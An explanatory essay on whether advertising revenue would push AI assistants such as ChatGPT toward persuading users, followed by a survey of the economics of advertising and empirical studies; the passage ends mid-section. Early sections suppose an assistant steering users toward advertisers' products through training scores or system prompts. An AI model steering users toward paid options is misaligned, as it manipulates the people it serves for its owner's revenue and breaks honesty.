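# Would ad-funded AI assistants be pushed toward persuading rather than informing?

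## What is an ad-funded assistant, and who pays it for what?

An ad-funded assistant is a conversational AI service that earns some of its revenue from advertisers. ChatGPT became one on 9 February 2026, when OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on its free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Google and Microsoft also sell ads in or beside their AI products' replies, while Anthropic has promised not to. Newspapers, broadcasters and search engines have long relied on advertising, but people bring an assistant a particular problem, often in some detail, and ask what they should do. Advertisers who help pay for that advice have an interest in its content, so their money could push assistants toward persuading users rather than informing them.

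An ad-funded assistant involves three parties. The user wants a good answer at little or no cost, the advertiser wants customers, and the assistant's owner wants revenue now and users who come back later. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the user gets free or low-cost access, and OpenAI gets money toward running the service. The advertiser gets a labelled space separate from the organic answer, which is the part of the reply that no one has paid to place or shape. For example, someone looking up recipes might see an ad for a meal kit under the reply. The advertiser also learns how many people saw and clicked the ad, but not what they wrote.

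These interests overlap a good deal. If the user would like a meal kit and the kit is decent, everyone gains. The interests conflict when the option that pays the owner is not the one that would serve the user best, and guiding the user to the paying option anyway is steering. *Claude is a space to think*, the post in which Anthropic committed to keeping its assistant Claude ad-free, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would go through stress, habits and surroundings, while an ad-funded one also has to weigh whether the conversation is a chance to sell something.

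### Informing and persuading

Informing improves a person's choice by that person's own standards. Persuading moves the choice, whether or not it improves.

Suppose a runner with sore knees wants shoes for under $100. An assistant informs her if it tells her about a cushioned $80 pair from a brand she had never heard of. It persuades her if it dwells on how many marathon winners wear a $180 pair that will do nothing for her knees. The difference is whether she ends up closer to what she would have picked with the relevant facts and time to think. Accuracy doesn't settle this, because both statements could be true. Motive doesn't either, because an ad written purely to sell can still contain the one fact she needed. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from how hard it is to observe whether she ended up closer to that choice.

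It is much easier to measure whether a choice moved at all. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define the effect of a commercial intervention π on a product x as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where u stands for the user's preferences and c for the context, such as the conversation so far. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends x, or the user selects it, with the intervention in place. The second is the same probability without it. If a brand comes up in 10% of such conversations normally and in 25% once its maker pays, the effect is 15 percentage points.

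Those 15 points could reflect people finding a better product or being led to a worse one. Qiu and Mei accept that commercial influence can help, because users face more information than they have the attention to sort through. They regard telling "welfare-enhancing assistance" from "conflicted influence" as the central problem. Telling them apart requires also measuring how well each person's choice suited them.

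### Paying per view, per click and per sale

Advertisers can pay per view, per click or per sale. Paying per view is the oldest method online, and the price is usually quoted per thousand views (CPM, or cost per mille). With per-click pricing (CPC), the advertiser pays only when someone clicks the ad. With per-sale pricing, the seller pays a commission when a purchase goes through.

OpenAI first charged advertisers by the view. According to the trade site PPC Land, the launch price was $60 per thousand views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, or six cents a view and about 3.3 million views for the smallest campaign. Some made-up rates show how this compares with charging by the click or by the sale. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, a thousand views produce ten clicks, and OpenAI would earn the same $60 by charging $6 a click. If one in twenty of those who click then buys, a thousand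 views produce half a sale on average, and OpenAI would need a commission of $120 per sale to earn $60.

The sums are equal, but each payment method gives the owner a different incentive. An owner paid per view earns more when people use the assistant more. Doubling the click rate adds nothing directly, though happier advertisers may bid more next month. An owner paid per click earns twice as much if the click rate doubles, and one paid per sale also gains when more of those clicks lead to purchases. Better matching and more effective persuasion can each raise all of these rates, and the owner's accounts would look the same either way.

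OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), which introduced per-click bidding on 5 May, argued that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward. That seems right, up to a point. A click shows that the ad caught someone's interest, and a purchase shows more than that, but neither shows that the buyer was better off than they would have been without the ad.

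OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August most ChatGPT campaigns used either per-click bidding or "outcome-optimized" bidding. In outcome-optimized bidding, the advertiser names a result, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and the ad system looks for people likely to produce it. The advertiser may still be paying for clicks, so this is not quite a commission, but it directs the system toward the same end. To learn from results, OpenAI needs advertisers to report what people did after the click. They do this through a pixel, which is tracking code on the advertiser's website, or through a direct data connection called the Conversions API.

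With a subscription, the owner's income depends on whether the user renews, not on which products the user buys, if any. The incentive is healthier in that respect, but an owner can win renewals with flattery as well as with help, and a subscription shuts out people who can't or won't pay. It is hard to say how many ChatGPT users that would be. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that OpenAI reported record numbers of users but did not break them down between free and paid plans.

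The two models can also be combined. Go costs $8 a month, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and its subscribers also see ads. People on the free tier can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

### Where an owner's aims enter the model

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches it to continue documents, but not specifically to help users. In post-training, the owner trains the model on examples of good replies, then has people or other models score its output and adjusts it to produce replies that score well. Anthropic guides this stage with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. When someone opens a chat, the model also receives a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and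 which the user usually never sees. A retailer might use it to keep the model focused on the retailer's own products.

An owner who wanted answers to favour advertisers could change either the training scores or the system prompt. Scores that rewarded purchases would train a different assistant from scores that rewarded only helpfulness. A system prompt is quicker to change, since a sentence added to it can apply to every new chat within hours. OpenAI says that it does neither. Its ad system matches ads to the conversation, and the company promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a commitment it calls answer independence. Anthropic worries partly that building ads into a model could have results that are hard to predict, even if the developer didn't mean to favour advertisers, because developers are still learning how the goals they set become specific behaviours.

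### ChatGPT's first ten months of ads

OpenAI moved into advertising quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had paused work on ads with an internal "code red" directive on 2 December 2025, PPC Land reported. The company confirmed its plans for ads on 16 January 2026 and launched them just over three weeks later. The ad business had passed $100 million in annualised revenue by 26 March and reached $1 billion by 31 August.

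Those figures are run rates, which scale a business's recent revenue up to twelve months. A month that brings in $250 million gives a run rate of $3 billion. For a fast-growing company, the run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the calendar year. It is also misleading when revenue is seasonal, as AdExchanger noted in *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*.

That second problem applies quite strongly to the latest figure. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that the ads business had an annualized run rate of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for advertisers, so the $2 billion is probably the better guide to the underlying business until January's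 numbers are in.

The ads' reach grew just as fast. At the end of August, OpenAI was selling them in over 40 countries. By 21 October the total was 89, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which also reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and over 100,000 advertisers since launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. OpenAI's October count includes everyone who has ever run a campaign, so the number active in a given week may be considerably lower. Much of the growth presumably came from Ads Manager, a self-service tool that lets small businesses buy ads without talking to a salesperson.

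Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so ads made up roughly 4% of revenue before the holidays and 6% at the peak. Even $3 billion a year in ad revenue comes to only $2.50 for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. The figure for people who see ads is somewhat higher than $2.50, because the 1.2 billion includes subscribers on ad-free plans.

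If OpenAI let ads damage trust in its answers, it would be risking a $50 billion business for a $3 billion one. But each free user brings in very little, and the obvious way to change that is to make each conversation worth more to sellers. Total revenue had also been flat for two months, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A company in that position has a strong reason to rely more on ads, the part of its business that is growing.

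### What the other companies do

Qiu and Mei compared the official positions of the main AI services as of May 2026. They found that the companies selling ads were cautious. These companies labelled their ads, and there was no disclosed case of an advertiser paying to appear in the generated text. Google has moved furthest since then. In May it was already placing ads above, below and sometimes within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. In late October it extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States, as Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*. Two weeks later Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, described an AI Mode answer with four sponsored placements.

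Google's position on ads in its Gemini app, the closest counterpart to ChatGPT, has shifted within a year. In December 2025 its head of global ads said the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that" (9to5Google, *Google says there are 'no plans' to put ads*, 2025). By April 2026 the company's chief business officer had told investors that a format that worked in AI Mode could move to Gemini, though Google was not rushing (Android Authority, 2026). In December 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for an engineering director to build ads for the app, and the listing described using context from several messages to match ads to users. Google later made the job title less explicit (Horne, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, 2026).

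| Service | Does the owner sell ads in it? | Stated position | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, on Free and Go | Labelled, separate from the answer, no influence on it | October 2026 |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google) | Yes | Labelled; can appear within AI Overviews in some markets | November 2026 |
| Gemini app (Google) | Not yet | "No plans" in 2025; hiring to build ads now | December 2026 |
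| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes | Below the answer, with a line explaining the link to the conversation | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed | Conversations may shape ads on Meta's other platforms | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | No | Shows products with a buy button; advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products | May 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | No ads, no advertiser influence, no unrequested product placement | May 2026 |

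Meta can earn advertising money from a conversation without showing an ad in it, because what a user tells the assistant may help Meta target ads on its other platforms later. OpenAI's separate, labelled box may not remain its only ad format. In September it began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some US advertisers, according to *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Reuters story. If a business sponsors the agent itself, the line between the ad and the rest of the conversation is less clear.

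Qiu and Mei's comparison omits Amazon, which doesn't fit their scheme well because its assistant works inside a shop. In May 2026, Amazon merged its shopping chatbot Rufus with Alexa+ to make Alexa for Shopping. Exploding Topics, a site that tracks consumer trends, cites an estimate that about 40% of Amazon sessions on Black Friday involved Rufus, and that these sessions accounted for 66% of purchases. That may be because people who already planned to buy were more likely to use Rufus. Still, Amazon has a financial stake in the sale itself, in addition to anything it charges sellers for prominence.

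Anthropic has given the fullest reasons for refusing ads, including a concern that ads would reward time spent in the app. It funds Claude through subscriptions and business contracts, so a promise of no ads is also a selling point. Anthropic says it will be open about why if it ever needs to revisit the policy. It also accepts that other companies might reasonably choose differently, and that advertising helps people discover products and keeps services such as email free.

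## What do the informative, persuasive and complementary views of advertising say?

Anthropic worries that ads would turn conversations into chances to sell, but concedes that ads help people discover products. Both ideas have long histories in economics, beginning with the puzzle of why ads work at all. In the textbook model of a competitive market, buyers have fixed tastes and already know every product, price and quality, so an ad gives them no reason to act differently. Yet companies keep paying for ads and buyers keep responding. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003), a survey of a century of research, sorts economists by how they explained this.

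The informative view is that advertising works by giving buyers new information about which products exist, their prices and their qualities. The persuasive view is that it works by changing tastes or beliefs without giving useful information. The complementary view is that people consume advertising along with the product and enjoy the product more because of it. Most economists on every side have accepted that a single ad can do all three at once, but they have disagreed about which effect usually matters most and how to tell whether buyers end up better off.

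### One sale, counted three ways

Suppose a travel mug costs $6 to make and sells for $10. A commuter would pay at most $8 for it, so she doesn't buy one. Then she sees an ad, her limit rises to $12, and she buys the mug. The seller makes $4 before paying for the ad. Her gain, called consumer surplus, is what the mug is worth to her minus the price, and it depends on why her limit rose.

If the ad misled her, perhaps by implying that the mug keeps coffee hot all day when it does so for only two hours, the mug is still worth $8 to her and she loses $2 by paying $10. The seller gains $4, because the mug cost $6 to make. Total surplus, which adds together everyone's gains and losses, therefore rises by $2 before the cost of the ad. The false impression led her to buy a mug that she valued above its production cost but would not otherwise have bought at $10. If the mug had cost $9 to make, the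 same ad would have reduced total surplus by $1, before the cost of the ad.

If the ad informed her, it told her something true that she hadn't known, that the mug keeps coffee hot all day. The mug is worth $12 to her, so she gains $2 and total surplus rises by $6.

The ad might instead have made the mug more enjoyable to use. Suppose it showed mountaineers drinking from the mug, and she now feels slightly adventurous when she uses hers on the train. The purchase gives the same gains of $2 and $6, but the ad also affected her before she bought anything. If watching it was worth $1 to her, she is $3 better off. But suppose the ad worked by making her feel $4 worse about the mug she already had. She would then pay up to $12 for a mug worth $8, because buying it also removes the bad feeling. She pays $10 and ends up $2 worse off than if she had never seen the ad. She loses as much as the misled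 buyer did, although she believes nothing false.

| Why her limit rose | Buyer | Seller | Total, before the cost of the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ad misled her | −$2 | +$4 | +$2 |
| The ad informed her | +$2 | +$4 | +$6 |
| The ad added enjoyment, and she didn't mind watching it | +$2 | +$4 | +$6 |
| The ad made her unhappy with what she had | −$2 | +$4 | +$2 |

The seller would pay up to $4 for any of these ads. If an ad costs $3 per sale, the misleading one is profitable but leaves everyone together $1 worse off. Sales and profits are the same in every row, so economists have had to use other evidence to judge which kind of ad is common.

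### The persuasive view

Alfred Marshall, writing between 1890 and 1919, separated constructive advertising, which tells people what is for sale and where, from combative advertising, which only moves buyers between rival sellers. Edward Chamberlin built advertising into economic theory in 1933, arguing that ads both inform people and create wants. Information about prices makes buyers quicker to switch when a price rises, while a want for a particular brand makes them slower. An ad that brings in more customers may also let the seller produce more cheaply at a larger scale. Chamberlin concluded that theory alone couldn't determine whether advertising raises prices. The economists who followed him mostly emphasized the creation of wants.

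Braithwaite had already set out the basic logic of that position in a 1928 paper that Bagwell thinks economists have unaccountably forgotten. She treated advertising as a selling cost meant to change what buyers value. In her view, what people would have paid before seeing an ad reflects their true preferences, so anything they buy because of the ad is worth less to them than they think. She concluded that advertising can leave buyers as a group better off only if it comes with a lower price, and only if the gain from the price cut outweighs the loss on purchases they would not otherwise have made.

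Braithwaite also considered the reply that a company with an expensive reputation won't risk it on bad products. She thought the effect was small. Some poor products earn a quick profit and disappear, and buyers can judge quality so badly that they stay with an inferior brand for years. She also pointed out that a reliable shopkeeper already vouches for the goods on the shelves. This last point applies quite well to AI, since an assistant that chose carefully for a user would make the brand's own assurances less necessary.

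Nicholas Kaldor added in 1950 that there is no market in which people can show how much advertising they want, because they don't buy ads separately. Ads come free, sellers recover the cost through sales of the product, and sellers choose the amount for their own purposes. Kaldor accepted that ads contain some information, but it comes from an interested party, and he thought advertising was a wasteful way to deliver it. He also expected it to make industries more concentrated. Larger companies can afford more ads, and the extra sales pay for still more, until only a few companies are left and each responds to any increase in the others' advertising. Concentration might still lower production costs, and Kaldor, like Chamberlin, didn't think the net effect could be determined from theory.

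John Kenneth Galbraith went further and argued that the main function of advertising was to create desires that people wouldn't otherwise have. The problem is that "tastes changed" can explain any purchase after the fact. The persuasive view also needs someone to decide which of a person's tastes are the real ones. Braithwaite chose the tastes people had before the ad. That is reasonable when an ad makes a misleading claim about a mug, but less so when someone has come to love jazz because a record label promoted it.

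### The informative view, and ads without facts

In the early 1960s a group of economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, started instead from what buyers don't know. George Stigler argued in 1961 that shops charge different prices for the same thing because finding the lowest price takes time, and people sensibly stop looking once the likely saving no longer justifies the effort. Ads make the search easier, so prices should move closer together. Lester Telser argued in 1964 that advertising is often how new companies get into a market, because nobody can buy from a company they have never heard of. He found little sign in industry data that advertising went with weaker competition.

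This works well for a supermarket flyer, but it is less obvious what anyone learns from a film star holding a can of cola. Nelson gave the best-known answer in *Advertising as Information* (1974), starting from a distinction he had drawn in 1970 between search and experience qualities. Buyers can check search qualities, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They discover experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only by using the product.

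Sellers usually don't benefit from lying about search qualities. A customer who sees that the dress looks nothing like the picture goes home without buying it and will be harder to convince next time. Sellers can still exaggerate a little, because someone who has already made the trip may buy a slightly disappointing dress rather than make another trip.

Buyers have less power over experience qualities because they can only refuse to buy again. Nelson thought this was enough to keep sellers honest about what a product is for, but not about how well it works. The makers of Pepto-Bismol, a stomach remedy, have no reason to attract people with athlete's foot. But they would call it the most soothing remedy even if it were the least soothing, so a sensible buyer ignores that claim.

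Nelson argued that the buyer can still learn that the brand advertises, and that better products gain more from advertising. An efficient company profits more from each extra customer, so it will tend to advertise heavily and offer a good deal. Companies also aim their ads at the people most likely to buy again, so an expensive soup is advertised in the *New Yorker* and Campbell's in *Good Housekeeping*. And ads remind people of a brand they have tried, which helps the brand most if they liked it. If all this is right, someone who naively believes the film star will still tend to buy the better product. Nelson called such people victims of "the most benign form of deception".

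Suppose, for example, that a new tea earns its maker $1 a packet, and anyone who likes it buys ten more packets. If eight in ten first-time buyers like it, each first-time buyer is worth $9 on average. If only one in ten likes it, each is worth $2. A campaign that costs $5 per new customer would be profitable for the good tea but not for the bad one, so running the campaign is evidence that the maker expects people to come back.

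Richard Schmalensee pointed out in 1978 that bad products are often cheaper to make. If the bad tea earns $5 a packet, each first-time buyer is worth $10, and its maker can outspend the good tea's maker on ads. Buyers who took ads as a sign of quality would then be wrong, and presumably they would eventually notice.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, worked out when advertising could signal quality to buyers who understand sellers' incentives. In their model, a monopolist launches a product and knows how many buyers it will satisfy. Buyers see only the price and ad spending, and the ads do nothing except use up money. Satisfied customers buy again in a second period. A seller with a good product therefore chooses the cheapest combination of price and ad spending that one with a bad product wouldn't find worth copying.

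This combination may not need to include ads, because price can also signal quality. A high launch price drives away some first-time buyers. If the good product costs more to make, its seller earns less on each sale, so it loses less than the bad seller at first. But it loses more later, because more of its lost buyers would have come back. When these effects cancel out, a high price reduces both sellers' profits equally and is no better as a signal than burning money on ads, so the good seller may use both. If the good product costs no more to make than the bad one, a low launch price is enough to signal quality, and the seller has no reason to burn money on ads.

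An ad with no facts in it can be informative, but only if buyers notice the spending on advertising, learn the product's quality by using it, and buy it often enough for repeat sales to be important to the seller. Nelson expected ads to matter less for expensive, durable goods, for which people would turn to friends, relatives and consumer magazines.

### The complementary view

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objected to explaining behaviour by changes in taste at all. They thought that economists who did this had stopped looking for an explanation. They proposed that people don't want market goods for their own sake. A household uses them to produce what it really wants, such as health, entertainment or social prestige, and advertising affects how much it gets from each purchase. In the simplest version,

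Z = g(A) · X

where X is the amount of the product, A is the amount of advertising, g(A) rises with A, and Z is the amount of, say, prestige. If the product costs p, each unit of prestige costs p/g(A). Suppose a $90 watch gives one unit of prestige without ads and one and a half with them. The ads have cut the price of prestige from $90 to $60 a unit. The buyer's taste for prestige is the same as before, and she buys the watch because prestige has become cheaper.

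This account explains what people buy better than whether they benefit. Stigler and Becker allowed that the household might believe it was getting more from the product "correctly or incorrectly". A commuter who was wrong about her mug and one who was right would both have a higher g and would behave identically. In a footnote, they added that any difference between persuasive and informative advertising must lie in its purpose or effect, not its content. For example, an offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents is both factual and extremely persuasive.

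Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat ads as something people have preferences about. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Murphy compared ads and products to popcorn and movies, each of which makes people want the other. Whether people like the ad itself is a separate question. An ad is a good if people would pay to see it, and a bad if they would accept it only in return for something. Most people wouldn't pay for television commercials. Becker preferred to think of the programmes as compensation for the advertising, although people usually say that the advertising pays for the programmes.

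Becker and Murphy argued that an ad that stirs up envy or guilt can be a "bad", lowering people's well-being, and still raise their demand for the product, much as unemployment makes people unhappy and also leads some of them to drink more. Chicago Booth quotes Becker as finding this easier to reconcile with consumer behaviour than the assumption that most ads make people happier. In *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, Quiggin (2006) accepted that shoes are better if they make the wearer feel like a basketball star, but argued that an ad can work just as well by making people discontented with the shoes they own. He concluded that, by the willingness-to-pay test, most of what we call advertising is a bad.

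The complementary view can therefore count against advertising as well as for it. Econlib's encyclopedia entry on advertising gives the favourable version, in which customers want an image along with their beer or car, and those who don't can buy the cheaper store brand. That holds as long as the store brand is as satisfying as it was before the ad. An ad that works by making people discontented lowers the value of the alternatives, even for people who never buy the product. People also can't avoid every ad. They can switch channels when they dislike a television commercial, but an ad on a passing bus reaches them anyway and gives them nothing in return. Bagwell compared such ads to pollution.

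### Do sellers advertise too much?

A seller deciding whether to run an ad considers its own profit but ignores buyers' gains, which leads to too little advertising, and rivals' losses, which leads to too much. In the informative version of the mug example, the ad raises total surplus by $6 but earns the seller only $4. If the ad costs $5 per sale, the seller won't run it, even though the total gain exceeds the cost. Now suppose the commuter already plans to buy a rival's $10 mug that is worth $11 to her, and an ad leads her to buy one worth $12 to her at the same price instead. If both mugs cost $6 to make, she gains $1, the advertiser gains $4 and the rival loses $4. The advertiser would pay up to $4 for an ad that raises total surplus by only $1.

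Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, found a reason for excess that doesn't need a rival. Imagine a monopolist with 1,000 regular sales that spends another $150 on ads. The ads allow it to raise its price by ten cents, which brings in $100 from people who would have bought anyway, and new sales bring in $50 more. The monopolist just breaks even. But the $100 has only moved from buyers to the seller, while the $150 paid for real work and materials. Society has spent $150 to create about $50 of value. For a small increase in advertising, the general formula is

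ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q · ΔP

where W is total surplus, Π the seller's profit, Q the number of units sold beforehand and P the price. A monopolist advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point ΔΠ is zero, so if ads raise the price, the last of them reduce total surplus.

The result was surprising because it doesn't depend on Braithwaite's choice of tastes and holds even if we judge the buyers by their tastes after the ad. Dixit and Norman found that competition between several sellers strengthened the case. But the result does depend on the ads raising the price, which informative ads often shouldn't be expected to do.

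It also depends on using the same tastes to judge both situations. Fisher and McGowan (1979), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that this ignores the ad's benefit to people who would have bought anyway. If an ad adds prestige to a perfume, existing customers get that prestige too. An example shows how much this matters. Suppose 120 people value a perfume at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10, and a bottle costs $2 to make. The seller earns most by charging $6, and 48 people buy. A $40 campaign then raises everyone's valuation by a fifth. The most profitable price becomes $7, 50 people buy, and the seller is $18 better off after paying for the ads.

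| Tastes used to value the perfume | Buyers' surplus before | Buyers' surplus after | Change in total surplus, after paying for the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those before the ads, throughout | $96 | $46 | −$32 |
| Those after the ads, throughout | $173 | $125 | −$30 |
| Those people had at the time | $96 | $125 | +$47 |

Prices, sales and profits are the same in every row. The losses come from Dixit and Norman's method, and the gain in the bottom row follows Fisher and McGowan's objection.

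Dixit and Norman (1979) replied to the objection. Goddard, in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, explained the reason for resisting a comparison like the bottom row. An ad that changes tastes changes the scale of measurement, so the two demand curves come from different preferences and subtracting one surplus from the other means little. This seems right if the ad changed what people want. If it gave them facts or a more enjoyable product, their preferences stayed the same and the bottom row is correct. The dispute about welfare therefore depends on why people respond to ads.

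In another comment titled *Advertising and Welfare*, Shapiro (1980) raised the separate problem that Dixit and Norman assumed the units sold before the ad had already gone to the people who would value them most after it. This is often false when there is more than one consumer. Some people who would love the product haven't heard of it, and the calculation misses the gain when it reaches them.

If buyers do benefit from the ads, sellers may advertise too little rather than too much. Becker and Murphy showed that a monopolist does so when buyers value the ad itself and more advertising wouldn't raise the product's price, because the seller can't collect everything buyers gain. In their theory, whether there is too much or too little advertising depends on several conditions, and they didn't claim that too little was the general case.

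When a market has many sellers, business stealing becomes a factor again. In a 1977 model by Butters, which Bagwell works through, all sellers make the same product and people know only the sellers whose ads reach them. Suppose the product is worth $12 to everyone and costs $6 to make, and each ad costs 60 cents to deliver. A seller advertising a price of $12 makes a sale only if the recipient has seen no other ad. With a $6 margin, the seller breaks even if that happens one time in ten, so sellers keep adding ads until only a tenth of people remain unreached. At that point it takes ten ads, or $6, to reach one more uninformed person, which is exactly what reaching that person is worth, so the market produces the ideal amount of advertising.

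This exact balance depends on the most expensive seller capturing the buyer's entire gain, which requires all buyers to value the product equally. When Mark Stegeman let valuations differ in 1991, he found that sellers would advertise too little.

Grossman and Shapiro (1984) let the products differ as well, so that an ad can help someone find a better fit and also take a customer from a rival. Bagwell gives a version with two sellers in which the price is

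P = c + √(2at)

where c is the cost of making the product, a measures the cost of reaching people with ads, and t measures how much they dislike a product that doesn't quite suit them. Cheaper ads mean lower prices, because more people can compare the sellers. They also mean lower profits, which may be why some professions have supported restrictions on their own advertising. Total advertising can be too high or too low in this version.

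Grossman and Shapiro found that markets produce too much advertising. Creane and Manduchi (2019), in *Informative Advertising in Monopolistically Competitive Markets*, noted that this result assumed every buyer receives at least one ad. Under that assumption, more ads can't bring in new buyers and can only improve matches or move customers between sellers. Creane and Manduchi modelled the sellers differently and found too little advertising, even when everyone receives an ad. If modelling choices can reverse the answer, Chamberlin was probably right that theory alone won't settle the question.

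In most of these models, ads reach people at random. An assistant that has learned a user's needs from a long conversation is closer to Santanu Roy's 2000 model, in which two sellers target ads at individuals. The sellers split the market, and each person receives exactly one ad and pays the full value of the product. No ad is wasted and total surplus is as high as it can be, but consumer surplus is zero.

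### Judging an assistant's recommendation

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to make better coffee at home, and it recommends an $80 grinder whose maker pays for the mention.

On the informative view, this is a good act if she didn't know that fresh grinding matters or that a decent grinder costs $80, but a bad one if the assistant says the grinder is quiet and it isn't. Claims about experience qualities are the main danger. Nelson advised consumers to believe what an ad says a product does and ignore what it says about how well the product does it, but a buyer can follow this advice only if she knows that a seller is behind the words. If she mistakes the recommendation for an unpaid answer, she will trust the claims she should discount. Nelson also relied on experience, since consumers, their parents and their grandparents had all had a chance to find out whether advertised brands were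 worth buying, while ChatGPT users have had ten months.

The commission could be evidence that the grinder is good, but only if she knew about it and it exceeded what the maker earns on a first sale. The maker could then recover it only if satisfied customers bought again. A maker with a $30 margin can afford a $20 commission whether the grinder is good or terrible. Most people also buy a grinder only once in several years, so even a good one brings few repeat sales.

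On the persuasive view, the assistant should be judged by what she wanted when she arrived. If she asked for better coffee and the assistant talks about the matte black finish until she cares about it, it has acted badly, even if every word is true and she is delighted with her purchase. A cheaper hand grinder, or advice to buy fresher beans, might have served her original aim better. An assistant that teaches her to taste differences she had never noticed is a harder case, because this also changes what she wants, yet few people would object. Stigler and Becker would say that she has acquired a skill and that her tastes have not changed.

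On the complementary view, the recommendation can be good without telling her anything useful, if a story about the grinder's designer makes her mornings more pleasant. It is bad if it works by making her ashamed of her instant coffee, however much she likes the grinder afterwards. Becker and Murphy's test is whether she would pay for the remark or pay to avoid it. OpenAI already runs a rough version of that test, since people on ChatGPT's free tier can give up some of their daily messages to turn ads off. For anyone who takes that offer, the ads have negative value, at least on average. But the choice covers all the ads together, so it can't show whether the grinder ad was worth having.

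## What has research on existing advertising found?

Sales figures can't show whether an ad informed buyers or misled them, so some researchers have compared states that ban ads with states that allow them, or experts with ordinary shoppers. More recently, internet companies have switched ads off for randomly chosen users or regions. Bagwell concluded from research up to 2003 that no single view of advertising holds in every market. The later experiments fit that conclusion and also suggest that many ads have surprisingly little effect.

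### Eyeglasses and yogurt

The best-known evidence for the informative view comes from eyeglasses, which some American states banned anyone from advertising. Benham (1972), in *The Effect of Advertising on the Price of Eyeglasses*, used a 1963 national survey to compare what people paid. The average pair cost $33.04 in states with a complete ban, about 25% more than the $26.34 average in states with no restrictions. Those averages come from only 177 buyers. Benham had data on 382 people for the combined price of glasses and an eye exam, which was $3.86, or about 10%, higher under a ban.

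Benham's explanation was that large, cheap shops need ads to draw customers from a wide area. Clinics and commercial firms, the category that included the big chains, served 36% of people where ads were legal and 15% where they were not. The ads didn't need to mention prices. Few of the eyeglass ads Benham found in Illinois newspapers did, and states that banned only price advertising had prices just $1.32 above those in unrestricted states. The $1.32 figure is shaky because it depended heavily on the buyers from New York.

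States that banned ads often had other rules that could raise prices, and optometrists said the cheap glasses were worse. Benham couldn't fully rule out either explanation. But the price gap hardly changed when he accounted for the number of optometrists and opticians in each state, and a small 1971 survey of shops found a similar gap for identical frames and lenses. The glasses averaged $31.70 in New Mexico, which restricted advertising, and $25.90 in Texas, which didn't. A newspaper editor in Albuquerque said some families had driven 288 miles to Texas to buy their glasses.

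The end of the bans provides a stronger test. Kobayashi and Muris report in *I Can See Clearly Now* that prices fell afterward. Muris isn't a neutral source, since he formerly chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which campaigned against such bans. FTC staff had also concluded that advertising restrictions raise prices without improving quality.

Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, tested more directly why people respond to ads. He reasoned that product information should mainly affect people who have never tried a brand, while a glamorous image should also affect those who have. Using records of what households bought and which commercials they saw, he found that ads for Yoplait 150, a newly launched yogurt, mainly influenced people who hadn't tried it. According to Adamopoulos's (2011) lecture slides on the paper, one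 more 30-second commercial a week had as much effect on a typical newcomer as a ten-cent price cut.

Ackerberg (2003), in *Advertising, learning, and consumer choice in experience good markets*, modelled how buyers learn about a product over time and again found that the ads mainly informed them. In this fuller model, the estimated effect of the ads on newcomers was about five times the effect on experienced buyers, but the estimate for experienced buyers was so imprecise that the two effects could have been equal.

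His test can distinguish the effect of information from the effect of image, but it can't show whether the information is true. A commercial that falsely promised a creamy yogurt would also work best on people who hadn't tasted it. Yogurt buyers would soon correct that mistake because they buy it often, but buyers of mattresses or insurance policies would not.

### Loan letters and headache pills

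Persuasion is easier to identify when a seller changes a part of an ad that gives the buyer no information. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied such changes in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010) with a South African lender that mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former customers. The lender randomly varied both the interest rate and the contents of the letter. Adding a photo of an attractive woman increased demand by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter, for example from 8% to 6% a month.

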